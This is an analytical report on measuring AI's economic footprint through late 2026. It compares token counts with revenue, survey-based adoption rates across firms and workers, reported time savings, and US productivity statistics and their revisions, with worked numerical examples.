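Token counts cover different periods, which are easy to mix up. 杨 (2026), in *中国电信董事长柯瑞文：10月Token调用规模超120万亿*, reports that China Telecom, a state-owned phone company, had more than 120 trillion tokens of traffic in October. Doubao's figure looks similar but is a daily total, so China Telecom's traffic is about a thirtieth as large. Tunguz describes Google's API traffic of 430 trillion tokens as an annual rate, although 10 billion a minute comes to about 430 trillion a month.

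### How tokens can grow tenfold while revenue doubles

A simple identity connects token counts to sales:

revenue = paid tokens × average price per token

Published token counts often include unpaid tokens. Revenue can grow more slowly than the count because a smaller share of tokens is paid for, the average price falls, or both. The average price can fall even if a company never changes its price list. For example, it could fall if a customer moved from asking a chatbot questions to using agents, which mostly re-read cached text billed at a lower rate.

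| | Price per million tokens | Tokens, year 1 | Bill, year 1 | Tokens, year 2 | Bill, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New input | $2.00 | 600 million | $1,200 | 1,400 million | $2,800 |
| Cached input | $0.20 | 0 | $0 | 8,000 million | $1,600 |
| Output | $10.00 | 400 million | $4,000 | 600 million | $6,000 |
| Total | | 1,000 million | $5,200 | 10,000 million | $10,400 |

The customer uses ten times as many tokens and pays twice as much. The average price per million tokens has fallen by 80 percent, from $5.20 to $1.04, although no listed price has changed.

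Price cuts can have a similar effect. Exponential View estimates that a 10 percent price cut raises use by 12 to 18 percent. At that rate, cuts deep enough to raise use tenfold would multiply revenue by only 1.2 to 2.3, though the estimate may not hold for price changes that large.

Real figures also show tokens growing much faster than sales. China Telecom's token traffic grew 15-fold between the start of 2026 and October, while its revenue from "intelligent services" was up just over 70 percent on a year earlier. Google's API traffic grew 52-fold in the year to December 2025, while revenue at Google Cloud, the division that sells access to the API, grew 48 percent. Both revenue figures include many other services, so neither comparison gives a price per token. OpenRouter's data give a better indication of price. 观察者网 reports that in September 2026 Chinese models handled 65 percent of OpenRouter's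 tokens but received 30 percent of developers' spending, which means the average token from a non-Chinese model cost about 4.3 times as much as one from a Chinese model.

Revenue can also grow faster than token counts. In a spring 2026 interview transcribed by Versolexis, Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, argued that Anthropic's revenue had roughly quadrupled since the start of the year while its computing power had grown much less. He inferred that its gross margin had risen from above 30 percent to at least 72 percent as customers competed for scarce capacity. If so, Anthropic was earning more from each unit of computing power, and its token count might not have reflected much of its revenue growth.

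### Prices at constant quality

The average price per token depends on both which models people choose and what each model costs. A constant-quality price removes the effect of model choice by tracking the price of the cheapest model that reaches a fixed level of ability at each date. By this measure, AI has become cheaper extremely quickly, though estimates of the pace vary.

观察者网 reports that the input price of representative models fell from $30 per million tokens in spring 2023 to $0.07 in mid-2026. The price fell by a factor of about 430, or about 6.5 per year, but the article does not compare models of equal quality. Patel, who sells analysis of the AI industry, said that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls to a hundredth or a thousandth of its starting level, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek matched OpenAI's GPT-4 at a six-hundredth of the cost. He does not explain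 in the interview how he reached these figures.

Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms alone make models three times more efficient each year. That would cut costs by a factor of about 36 over the period of the Chinese price comparison. Cheaper chips, thinner profit margins and differences in quality would have to account for the remaining factor of 12.

Customers may pay more per token even while the price of a given level of ability falls sharply. According to 金融界, the average price of Chinese models roughly doubled, from 6.8 yuan in the second half of 2025 to 13.46 yuan in 2026, after two years of price war. Typical foreign models released in 2026 cost about 118 yuan on the same scale. Averages can rise partly because many customers want the newest model. Patel expected models as good as the one his firm was using to become 100 times cheaper within a year, but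 called this irrelevant because the firm would by then be using a much better one. Such a buyer gets better results for the money rather than a lower bill. Statisticians face the same difficulty in separating price changes from quality changes when they build price indices for GDP.

A model with a higher price per token can still cost less per task. Patel said Anthropic's Mythos cost five or ten times as much per token as an earlier model, but used so many fewer tokens that most tasks cost less. At five times the price, a task costs less only if Mythos uses less than a fifth of the tokens. Patel had no access to Mythos at the time, so the claim was second-hand.

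### Why token counts have grown

A token count can be broken into three factors:

tokens = users × tasks per user × tokens per task

User growth explains only part of the recent growth in tokens. Between October 2025 and May 2026, Google's token total grew by a factor of about 2.5, while monthly users of its Gemini app grew by a factor of 1.4, from about 650 million to 900 million. If users of Google's other AI products grew at the same rate, tokens per user rose by about 80 percent in seven months. This estimate is rough because Google also puts AI in products such as Search, where one new feature can add trillions of tokens.

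OpenRouter's data suggest that tasks are getting longer. *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025) reports that the platform grew from about 10 trillion tokens a year to more than 100 trillion. XAGI Labs' *OpenRouter's State of AI* reports that input quadrupled and output tripled in 2025, mainly because of programming. If those are averages per request and cover about the same period as the platform's growth, the number of requests grew only about 2.5 times, and longer requests account for most of the increase in tokens. The share of OpenRouter's tokens from models that write out their reasoning rose from almost none to more than half.

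Each cause of growth says something different about value:

- **More users.** Someone who chooses to open a chatbot presumably expects to gain from it. Someone who receives an AI summary above a list of search results has made no such choice, and may scroll past it.
- **More tasks per user.** People who return to a tool have usually found it useful, so repeated use is better evidence of value than a first trial. It is weaker evidence where employers reward staff for using more tokens.
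- **Longer reasoning.** Extra reasoning adds value when it turns a wrong answer into a right one. On an easy question it only adds to the bill.
- **Waste.** Re-reading, failed attempts and retries add tokens without adding results. Some re-reading is a necessary cost of long tasks, but a better-designed agent would do less of it.

A few heavy users can also dominate the total. Suppose 999 people each ask five questions a day, at 1,000 tokens a question, and one programmer runs a coding agent that uses 7 million tokens a day. The 999 people together use only about 5 million. If a second programmer starts using a similar agent just as heavily, the total rises by more than half, although the number of users has hardly changed.

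### What a token is worth

Many customers pay for AI by the token, but they pay several times more for tokens from some models than from others, so token counts are not a consistent measure of value. Liu Liehong, who heads China's National Data Administration, considers token use a key indicator of the AI industry's ability to create value, according to CnTechPost. Fortune (2026) quotes him describing tokens as "the settlement unit linking technological supply with commercial demand."

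The benefit of a token varies even more than its price. Patel said an employee spent a few thousand dollars on tokens to build a tool that identifies the materials in pictures of computer chips. The employee, who had worked at Intel, said a whole team there had built and maintained such a tool. Another customer could spend the same sum on an agent that fails repeatedly and produces nothing.

Token counts have advantages over revenue. They can be available within days, don't depend on accounting rules, and include free use. They also include open models when a company such as OpenRouter handles the traffic. They miss models that people run on their own machines, which may be a large gap, since Pichai says people have downloaded Google's small Gemma models more than 900 million times. Generating tokens requires computing power, so a count also partly measures how many chips a company has. Pichai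 said in July that Google could not meet all the demand for its models, so its token count understated what customers wanted.

Completed tasks would be a better unit than tokens, and the cost of each accepted result would be better still. That cost includes failed attempts and the time people spend checking the work:

cost per accepted result = (token cost per attempt + checking cost per attempt) ÷ share of attempts accepted

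In the invented example below, a firm replaces a cheap model with a dearer one.

| | Cheaper model | Dearer model |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $2 | $10 |
| Tokens per attempt | 1 million | 0.6 million |
| Token cost per attempt | $2 | $6 |
| Checking cost per attempt | $10 | $10 |
| Share of attempts accepted | 50% | 90% |
| Tokens per accepted result | 2 million | 0.67 million |
| Token spending per accepted result | $4 | $6.67 |
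| Full cost per accepted result | $24 | $17.78 |

For the same amount of accepted work, the firm's token count falls by two-thirds, its AI supplier's revenue rises by two-thirds, and the firm's own costs fall by a quarter. Someone who looked only at tokens would conclude that the firm was using AI less.

Existing evidence covers parts of this calculation. Experiments that time workers with and without AI measure finished tasks but usually leave out the cost of the tokens. An economist at Patel's firm graded about 2,000 work tasks and judged that AI could do about 3 percent of them, which measures ability rather than work done. Pichai reports that a team working on Google's Chrome browser is on course to finish a two-year project in three months with AI's help. A finished project is the right kind of unit, but this is one company's forecast for one project, and it doesn't include the cost.

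Outsiders cannot easily calculate the cost per accepted result for the whole economy. Soto and colleagues point out that large customers may not pay the posted prices, and only the customer knows which results it kept and how long checking took. A firm could keep such records for its own work, and they would be more useful than its token count in deciding whether to set a spending cap.

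## How many people and firms use AI, and how much

Token counts don't show how many people and firms account for the growth. Surveys measure this directly, but their results vary widely. In late 2025, three careful American surveys estimated that 18 percent of firms used AI, 41 percent of workers used it at work, and 78 percent of jobs were at firms that used it. All three figures can be roughly right because they measure different things.

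AI adoption rates can differ widely depending on what they count. Suppose a town has one company with 90 employees and ten shops with one employee each. Only the company uses AI, and half its employees use it. Then 9 percent of firms (one in 11) use AI, 45 percent of workers use it, and 90 percent of jobs are at a firm that uses it.

### Three surveys compared

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff note, compares three surveys. The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey covers firms, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's Survey of Business Uncertainty covers executives. The Real-Time Population Survey covers workers and comes from the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming, who describe it in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024).

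| | Census survey of firms | Population survey of workers | Atlanta Fed survey of executives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | About 20,000 every two weeks | 5,000 to 6,000 a quarter, ages 18 to 64 | 1,032 in November 2025 |
| Question | Did the business use AI in any of its functions? | Do you use generative AI for your job? | Which of seven kinds of AI does the firm use? |
| Period | Last two weeks | Current use, then a follow-up about last week | Current use |
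| Weighting | Every firm counts equally | Workers, weighted to match the population | Firms count in proportion to their employees |
| Rate in late 2025 | 18% of firms | 41% of workers | Firms with 78% of jobs |

Each survey has weak points. The Census Bureau contacts 200,000 businesses at a time, and only about one in ten responds. Bick and colleagues recruit their respondents online, which could attract people unusually comfortable with technology. To check for this, they compared their results with a Pew Research Center survey that sampled postal addresses and included people without internet access. Pew found that 27 percent of adults under 65 had used ChatGPT by February 2024, and the online survey found 29 percent later that year, so any bias is probably small. Allen points out that executives may feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency.

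Adoption figures also depend on the period over which use is counted. In a Gallup poll covered in WICPA's *Rising AI adoption spurs workforce changes, new survey finds* (2026), half of American employees used AI in their jobs, including people who used it only a few times a year. Only 28 percent used it at least a few times a week, and 13 percent used it daily.

### How weighting raises the rate

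Large firms are rare, but they employ most people and use AI more. The table combines Allen's breakdown of American firms and jobs with AI adoption rates up to early October 2026. Willison (2026) calculated these rates from Census data for *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. The rate for the smallest firms is a simple average of the rates for four narrower size classes.

| Employees | Share of firms | Share of jobs | Share of firms using AI |
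|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95% | 26.6% | 22.6% |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 40.7% |

Weighting each adoption rate by the share of firms gives the ordinary rate:

0.95 × 22.6 + 0.026 × 27.9 + 0.015 × 33.5 + 0.009 × 40.7 = 23.1 percent

Weighting by the share of jobs gives a rate about half as high again, from the same answers:

0.266 × 22.6 + 0.076 × 27.9 + 0.097 × 33.5 + 0.562 × 40.7 = 34.3 percent

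The true effect of weighting by employment is larger, because the top size class lumps a firm of 300 people together with one of 300,000. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a paper by Census researchers, used finer data and found that weighting by employment raised the adoption rate for the winter of 2025–26 from 18 to 32 percent. It puts adoption at 50 to 60 percent among very large firms in information, professional services and finance.

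Weighting explains only part of the gap between the surveys of firms and executives. Allen attributes a considerable share of the gap to the mix of firms in each sample, but even when weighted by employment, the Census rate is 32 percent, 46 points below the executives' 78 percent. The wording of the question probably matters more. The Atlanta Fed's question lists robotics and data processing with machine learning, so a firm can count as a user without using a chatbot. If only large language models count, the executives' rate falls to 54 percent. A list may also remind people of uses they would otherwise forget.

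The Census rate also looks too low compared with the survey of workers. A firm uses AI if any of its employees use it for work, so the share of workers at firms that use AI should be at least as high as the share of workers who use it themselves. Yet 35 percent of workers said in November 2025 that they had used generative AI for work in the previous week, while the firms that reported any AI use in two weeks employed only 32 percent of workers. The two groups don't match exactly, because the workers' survey also covers government staff and the self-employed, but firms probably missed some of their employees' use. About one in ten Census respondents answered that they did not know, and Allen suggests that others may read the question as covering only substantial use.

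### The changing Census question

Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". A factory that used a chatbot only for marketing could truthfully answer no. The bureau then asked about use in "any of its business functions", and the rate jumped from about 10 percent to 17 percent, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). The pattern across industries suggests that the old question missed office work. Allen reports that the rate rose by 47 percent in professional services, where office work is the product, and by 159 percent in manufacturing.

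Several researchers had concluded from the low rates under the old question that firms were slow to adopt AI. The St. Louis Fed economists think the contrast with workers was mostly an illusion. European statisticians give firms a list of eight AI technologies and ask about use for any purpose. The share of firms there that use AI for any purpose is about five times the share that use it in production. If the same ratio held in the United States, where 7 percent of firms used AI in production in early 2025, 34 percent would have used it for some purpose. Under the new question, the rate was half that. Part of the shortfall may come from the new question's lack of a list, since occasional Census supplements with more detailed questions have found higher rates.

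Comparisons over time are safe only within one wording. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's compilation of Census data, gives these rates for all American businesses with employees:

| Two weeks ending | Share using AI |
|---|---|
| November 16, 2025 | 17.3% |
| April 5, 2026 | 19.8% |
| June 28, 2026 | 21.7% |
| October 4, 2026 | 24.6% |
| October 18, 2026 (reworded) | 24.2% |
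| November 1, 2026 (reworded) | 25.0% |

The October change replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order. Willison reports that the new question lists different examples and includes a note that the term formerly meant AI. The rate hardly changed, so the new name does not seem to have confused many respondents.

Workers' use has grown at a similar pace. In Bick, Blandin and Deming's quarterly series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, the share of workers using generative AI for work rose from 35.1 percent in the second quarter of 2025 to 45.2 percent a year later. In May 2026, 62 percent of adults under 65 used it in or outside work, according to the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026).

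### User counts for the main products

Worldwide figures come from the AI companies. According to Bick and colleagues, OpenAI reported 300 million weekly ChatGPT users for December 2024. OpenAI had passed a billion active users by July 2026. Google's Gemini app had passed a billion by October 2026, according to Rijo.

Adding these counts together would overstate the number of people who use AI, because many people use more than one product. In the American survey of late 2024, 28 percent of adults used ChatGPT, 17 percent used Gemini and 14 percent used AI built into other software such as Microsoft's. Those shares add up to 59 percent, but only 40 percent of adults used any generative AI. Monthly counts are higher than weekly ones because they include people who open an app only once or twice a month.

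### Has AI spread faster than the computer and the internet?

Bick and colleagues compare technologies at the same age, counting from each one's first mass-market product. They chose the starting dates partly by asking ChatGPT. The starting date for the personal computer is August 1981, when IBM released the IBM PC. The date for the internet is April 1995, when the US National Science Foundation retired its own network and opened the way to commercial traffic. The date for generative AI is November 2022, when ChatGPT was released.

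They also modelled their questions on those the US government had asked about computers since 1984. The table gives their original estimates for AI at two years. Those at three years come from their later updates, including *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) and *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Outside of Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming).

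| Share using it | Generative AI at 2 years | Generative AI at 3 years | Computer at 3 years | Internet at 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 40% | 55% | 20% | 20% |
| For work | 27% | 41% | 25% | No data |
| Outside work | 34% | 50% | 5% | No data |

Part of the rise between the two AI columns comes from a revision by Bick and colleagues, who later raised their estimate of overall use in late 2024 from 40 to 45 percent. Even so, AI was well ahead of the computer at three years, including at work, where the original paper had found the two about equal. AI passed 60 percent in its fourth year, a level the internet reached only in its seventh.

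The choice of start date affects the result. Three popular home computers, including the Apple II, went on sale in 1977. If adoption is measured from that year, 25 percent of workers used a computer after seven years, and AI's lead is larger.

Price is a more serious problem for the comparison. A computer was expensive in 1984, and going online in 1995 required a modem and a subscription. ChatGPT was free and ran on devices that people already owned. By 2022, about 97 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 lived in a home with internet access. The gap in adoption between AI and the computer is also far wider outside work, where people pay for their own equipment, than at work, where employers usually buy it. This pattern is consistent with low cost explaining much of the speed of AI adoption.

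The data therefore suggest that generative AI has reached users faster than the computer or the internet did. They don't show that it has spread faster than any earlier technology, because computers and the internet both required new equipment. It would be fairer to compare AI with other free services that run on existing devices, such as social networks. Bick and colleagues warn that equal adoption at work need not mean equal benefits. Later sections cover what followed the spread of computers and smartphones.

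### Trying AI and relying on it

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that the comparison between the adoption of generative AI and that of the computer leaves out how intensively people use each, as well as the cost of buying a computer. They argue that generative AI might have spread more slowly than the computer did if the measure included intensity.

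According to the FRED Blog post *Does generative AI save time at work?*, 39.2 percent of workers in the second quarter of 2026 had used generative AI for work in the previous week. That is 87 percent of the workers who said they used it at all, so few of them had only tried it once. Daily use is less common, but Gallup found that it rose from 8 percent of workers in mid-2025 to 13 percent by early 2026.

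Data on hours support Narayanan and Kapoor. Bick and colleagues estimate working time spent with AI from the number of days and the time per day that people report. For example, someone with a 40-hour week might report using AI on several days, but not every day, for between 15 minutes and an hour each day. That could mean anything from two days of 15 minutes, or 1.3 percent of the week, to four days of an hour, or 10 percent. Combining these ranges for all workers, including those who never use AI, gives an estimate of 1.3 to 5.4 percent of work hours in November 2024. A newer series from Bick and colleagues has a single estimate, which rose from 4.1 percent in 2024 to 6.3 percent by the second quarter of 2026.

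Nobody has the data to compare how quickly people adopted AI and the computer by hours of use, because the government did not ask in 1984 how long people used their computers. AI could be far ahead of the computer in number of users but behind it in hours of use.

AI use is also spread thinly across tasks. The St. Louis Fed economists asked nearly 14,000 workers which parts of their jobs they regularly did with AI. In more than 80 percent of occupations, at least one worker in five used it. Adoption ranged from 87 percent of computer research scientists to 5 percent of animal caretakers. But fewer than 3 percent of tasks were regularly done with AI by a majority of the workers who do them, and that share did not exceed 70 percent for any task. Even in jobs where nearly everyone uses AI, people use it for different things.

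Whether people use AI depends on more than whether it can do their tasks. Among medical secretaries, 17 percent have adopted it, compared with the 61 percent predicted from the tasks in their job, and economists cite privacy rules and the consequences of errors as reasons. Experience also seems to matter, since people who had used AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks than newer users did. This suggests that newer users will use it for more tasks as they learn, but it could also mean that the keenest people started first.

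Firms show a similar pattern. The Census researchers found that 57 percent of firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. The American part of the sample comes from the Atlanta Fed's survey. On average across the four countries, 69 percent of firms used AI. More than two-thirds of the executives used it themselves, for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. About nine in ten executives reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity over the previous three years.

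The adoption rate will become less informative as it nears its limit. 75 percent of the executives expected their firms to use AI at any point in the next three years, six points above the current rate. If they are right, most further growth in AI use will come from firms that already use it.

### From time saved to productivity

Bick and colleagues also asked users how many more hours they would have needed to do the previous week's work without AI. In November 2024, the answers averaged 5.4 percent of users' working time, or a little over two hours in a 40-hour week. Averaged across all workers, including non-users, the saving was 1.4 percent of hours.

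The authors convert this into a productivity gain in two steps. They first weight each hour saved by the worker's wage, on the assumption that better-paid workers produce more per hour. They then multiply by labour's share of production costs, because AI has saved labour but has not added machines or buildings:

gain in output = labour's share × (wage-weighted hours saved ÷ wage-weighted hours worked)

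Suppose one worker earns $60 an hour and another earns $20, and both work 40 hours. The first saves two hours with AI and the second saves none. Together they save 2 of 80 hours, or 2.5 percent. Weighted by wages, the saving is $120 of $3,200, or 3.75 percent. Multiplying that by a labour share of 0.57 gives a 2.1 percent rise in output.

In the survey, weighting by wages raised the saving from 1.4 to 1.9 percent, because AI users earn more than average. Multiplying that by 0.57 gave a potential gain of 1.1 percent. The economist Daron Acemoglu had reached a similar figure, 0.7 percent, from estimates of which tasks AI could help with.

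The result is only "potential" because the calculation assumes that people can judge how long their work would have taken without AI, and that they spend the saved time producing more. Bick and colleagues point out that workers may instead take longer breaks without telling their employer, which would make them better off but would not raise measured output. This would help explain why workers report saving time while executives see no effect.

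The FRED Blog's newer estimates are that AI saved 1.6 percent of all work hours in 2024 and 2.2 percent by the second quarter of 2026. With the same wage weighting and labour share, the potential productivity gain would have risen from about 1.2 to 1.7 percent. Productivity growth depends on the increase in this gain, not its level, and half a percentage point over about a year and a half would add roughly 0.3 points a year, well within ordinary revisions to the official figures.

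Nearly all of the increase in time saved came from new users. Dividing the hours saved by the share of workers who used AI in the previous week gives a saving of about 5.7 percent of working time per user in 2024 and 5.6 percent in 2026. The survey therefore shows no sign that the typical user saves more time than before, even though AI models improved greatly in between. Newer users may have less to gain than early ones, which would hide larger savings among experienced users.

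### Paying firms and heavy users

Payment data give a much higher adoption rate for firms than the Census survey does. More than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026, according to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). At the time, only about 24 percent of firms told the Census Bureau they had used AI in the past two weeks. The payment figure appears to come from Ramp, a company that provides payment cards and expense software to businesses. If so, it covers only Ramp's customers, who may not be typical of American firms. It also counts firms that pay for a subscription but barely use it. But payment records don't depend on a respondent knowing what colleagues do, so they may capture use that the Census survey misses.

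A small group of workers uses AI much more than average. In November 2024, 8 percent of people who used AI at work reported using it for more than four hours on the days they used it. Someone who does that five days a week uses AI for over 20 hours, compared with one hour for someone who uses it for half an hour on two days. Time savings were less concentrated. About a fifth of users reported saving at least four hours in a week, and the published distribution implies that they account for at least 36 percent of all hours saved.

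People who spend more time using AI do not always benefit more from it. In an employee survey from the second quarter of 2026 quoted by Human Progress, people who used AI for coding or to automate processes were the most likely to report a productivity gain, at 77 percent. The most common uses were not the ones most strongly linked to such gains.

Heavy use probably explains much of why AI revenue grew faster than adoption. The share of American workers using AI grew by a factor of about 1.5 from the end of 2024 to the middle of 2026. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew about sixteenfold between the start of 2025 and August 2026. Customers outside the United States and people who use AI only at home contributed to this revenue growth, but spending per user must also have risen sharply. The typical worker's hours with AI did not rise nearly as much, so the extra spending most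 likely came from a minority of users and from AI agents.

Surveys are bad at detecting that kind of growth. Bick and colleagues ask how long people spend "actively using" AI, which made sense when using AI meant typing questions into a chatbot. A programmer who spends ten minutes giving an agent a job that runs all night would report ten minutes of use.

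## What productivity statistics show so far and how late they show it

Productivity statistics can capture uses of AI that surveys miss, such as an agent's overnight work. But they mix AI's effect with everything else that changes output, and statistical agencies publish them late and then revise them.

### Where growth in output per hour comes from

Growth accounting starts from total output:

output growth = capital share × growth in capital + labour share × (growth in hours + growth in labour quality) + TFP growth

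The two shares are the fractions of income that go to owners of capital and to workers, and they add up to 1. Labour quality rises when experienced or well-educated people work more of the hours. Subtracting the growth in hours from both sides gives labour productivity:

growth in output per hour = capital share × growth in capital per hour + labour share × growth in labour quality + TFP growth

The labour share in US nonfarm businesses fell to 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (Times of Oman, 2026), which summarizes a Bureau of Labor Statistics release. That leaves 47 percent for capital. If, for example, output per hour grows by 2.1 percent, capital per hour by 2 percent and labour quality by 0.4 percent, then capital contributes 0.47 × 2 = 0.94 percentage points and labour quality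 contributes 0.53 × 0.4 = 0.21 points. The remaining 0.95 points are growth in total factor productivity (TFP).

AI could affect every term. Servers and purchased software add to capital, a shift from clerks to engineers raises labour quality, and getting more out of the same staff and equipment raises TFP. Because TFP is a remainder, it also includes whatever statisticians fail to measure. For example, if a factory adds a night shift on its existing machines, measured TFP rises even though the technology is the same.

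TFP figures also take much longer to appear. BLS released its 2025 results in *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries* on November 20, 2026, nearly 11 months after the year ended. On that schedule, the industry figures for 2026, when AI revenue grew fastest, will come out in late 2027.

### The latest figures and how they change

Labour productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, as output rose 3.7 percent and hours only 0.1 percent. An annual rate shows what would happen if the quarter's pace lasted a year, so productivity rose about 0.9 percent during the quarter itself. It rose 2.1 percent over the year ending in that quarter. Productivity grew at annual rates of 2.1 and 3.6 percent in the last two quarters of that year, so growth in the first two must have averaged an annual rate of only about 1.4 percent.

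The 3.6 percent figure is already out of date. BLS published it on November 5, according to Newsroom America, when the government had released only the first of its three GDP estimates for the quarter. That estimate put GDP growth at 3.4 percent (Wiseman (2026), in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*). On November 25 the government raised it to 4.3 percent, citing stronger consumer spending and business investment, including investment in AI (Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). If growth in nonfarm business output is revised up by the same 0.9 points and hours don't change, quarterly productivity growth would be about 4.5 percent, and growth over the year about 2.3 percent.

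Revisions of that size are common. The table compares BLS's first estimates with later ones. The 2025 figures come from BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), a later BLS release, and two reprints of BLS text in the trade paper Used Car News, *Productivity Jumped in Q4* and *Productivity Increased in Q4*.

| Period | First estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025, annual rate | 4.9% | 5.2% |
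| Fourth quarter of 2025, annual rate | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| Second quarter of 2026, annual rate | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| 2025 compared with 2024 | 2.2% | 2.1% |

A single quarter is a poor guide to the trend even without revisions. When BLS first reported productivity growth at an annual rate of 4.9 percent for the third quarter of 2025, growth over the previous four quarters was 1.9 percent. The Productivity Institute notes that the report was also two months late because of a 43-day government shutdown.

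Some revisions affect several years at once. In early 2026, BLS cut its estimates of hours worked in every quarter from the second quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025 but left output unchanged, which raised output per hour. Together with one new quarter of data, this raised average productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 percent a year. Over six years, the difference adds up to roughly 1 percent of output per hour, about as much as the whole gain from AI that Bick and colleagues thought possible by late 2024.

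### Why productivity growth picked up

Output per hour has grown an average of 2.2 percent a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5 percent a year from 2007 to 2019. It is now about 5 percent higher than it would have been at the old pace. *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares different years and finds a larger pickup, from 1.3 percent a year in 2013–19 to 2.4 percent since 2022. Economists broadly agree that measured growth has been faster, but disagree about whether AI caused it and whether it will last.

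Brynjolfsson thinks that firms spent the first years after ChatGPT's release learning to use AI, and that this preparation began to raise output in 2025. The cut in estimated hours supports this view, because it means that businesses produced the same output with less labour than statisticians had thought. However, the annual figures do not suggest that 2025 was a turning point. Productivity grew 2.1 percent that year, slightly less than the 2.3 percent that Fortune (2026) gives for 2024.

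Carollo and colleagues think most of the change predates current AI, so something else must have started it. In *What the Federal Reserve Is Saying*, Pethokoukis (2026) takes their paper to mean that AI has played little or no part in the upturn. Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh told Congress in July that AI had made workers "a bit more productive".

The timing argument is strong against the claim that AI caused the whole pickup, but weaker against the claim that AI explains some of the growth in 2025 and 2026, because one cause can fade as another takes over. Suppose that changes during the pandemic added 0.7 points a year to productivity growth at first but only 0.4 points by 2026, while AI's contribution rose from zero to 0.3 points. Total growth would stay the same, so the aggregate figures would not show AI's contribution. Brynjolfsson's reading has the same problem, because even if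 growth was faster in 2025, the aggregate figures would not show why.

The research also lags behind the technology. Carollo and colleagues published their paper in November 2026 but did most of the analysis in June. The combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic more than doubled between March and October, so much of the paid use is too recent to appear in their data.

Fortune calls AI's contribution modest because a St. Louis Fed estimate puts it at 1.1 percent by late 2024, compared with overall growth of 1.6 percent in 2023 and 2.3 percent in 2024. But the 1.1 percent is a total since 2022, and the other two figures are for single years. A fairer comparison adds the two years together:

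- Total growth in 2023 and 2024 was about 3.9 percent.
- Growth at the old rate of 1.5 percent a year would have been about 3.0 percent.
- The extra growth was therefore about 0.9 percent, slightly less than the estimated AI gain.

On these numbers, AI could account for all of the extra growth in those two years. But the estimate matches the potential gain from Bick and colleagues' survey and, like it, assumes that people spent all the time they saved producing more. If they spent half of it that way, AI would explain about 0.55 of the 0.9 points of extra growth.

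Other researchers have asked whether the economy has entered a lasting period of faster productivity growth, whatever the cause. The St. Louis Fed's *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality* reports a 25 percent probability that it had by the first quarter of 2026. The estimate comes from a regime-switching model, which assumes that productivity growth alternates between a high average and a low one and uses the data to estimate how likely each is at present. A few strong quarters raise the probability of the high average only a little, because strong quarters have also occurred in slow periods.

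The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) also finds no strong evidence of a lasting change in two well-known productivity measures. But its economists think the current evidence resembles the mixed signals of the early 1990s, just before a long productivity boom, and they are cautiously optimistic. Both publications use data from before the strong third quarter of 2026.

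### Comparing industries by their exposure to AI

If AI is raising productivity, the rise should appear first in industries whose work AI can do. Soto and colleagues tested this in July 2026 by sorting industries into three groups:

| Exposure to AI | Industries |
|---|---|
| High | Information, finance, professional and business services |
| Medium | Wholesale trade, retail trade, manufacturing, education and health services |
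| Low | Utilities, construction, leisure and hospitality, transportation and warehousing |

To estimate productivity growth in each group, they took the growth of real value added, which is output minus purchased inputs, adjusted for inflation, and subtracted the growth in total hours, estimated as employment times average weekly hours. Productivity seems to grow faster in the more exposed groups. But the trends in all three groups have been fairly steady, so the highly exposed industries have not clearly pulled further ahead since AI arrived.

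The relevant evidence would be a change in the gap between the groups. These invented growth rates show the difference:

| | Before AI | Later, common cause | Later, possible AI effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| High exposure | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| Low exposure | 0.5% | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Gap | 2.0 points | 2.0 points | 2.8 points |

In the middle case, growth has risen by half a point everywhere, which suggests a cause that has little to do with AI. In the last case, the gap has widened by 0.8 points. Soto and colleagues would treat a widening gap as early evidence of AI's effect, but would caution that exposed industries may have been on a different trend for other reasons.

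The test could miss a real effect. An industry group as broad as manufacturing averages together factory workers who hardly use AI and office staff who use it daily. If construction firms also gain from AI, their progress narrows the gap between the groups. The pandemic also complicates the comparison, because hotels, restaurants and airlines, all in the low-exposure group, lost most of their customers in 2020 and then recovered.

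Results for the information sector alone are more positive. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026) finds that the sector's productivity has grown much faster than usual since generative AI appeared, and much faster than in the economy as a whole. Programmers and media workers may be getting more done with AI, but some of the gain may come from producing AI, because the sector includes software companies that sell it. Carollo and colleagues report that AI developers now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output, and their sales have grown very fast. Gains from producing AI would be little evidence of whether customers benefit from it.

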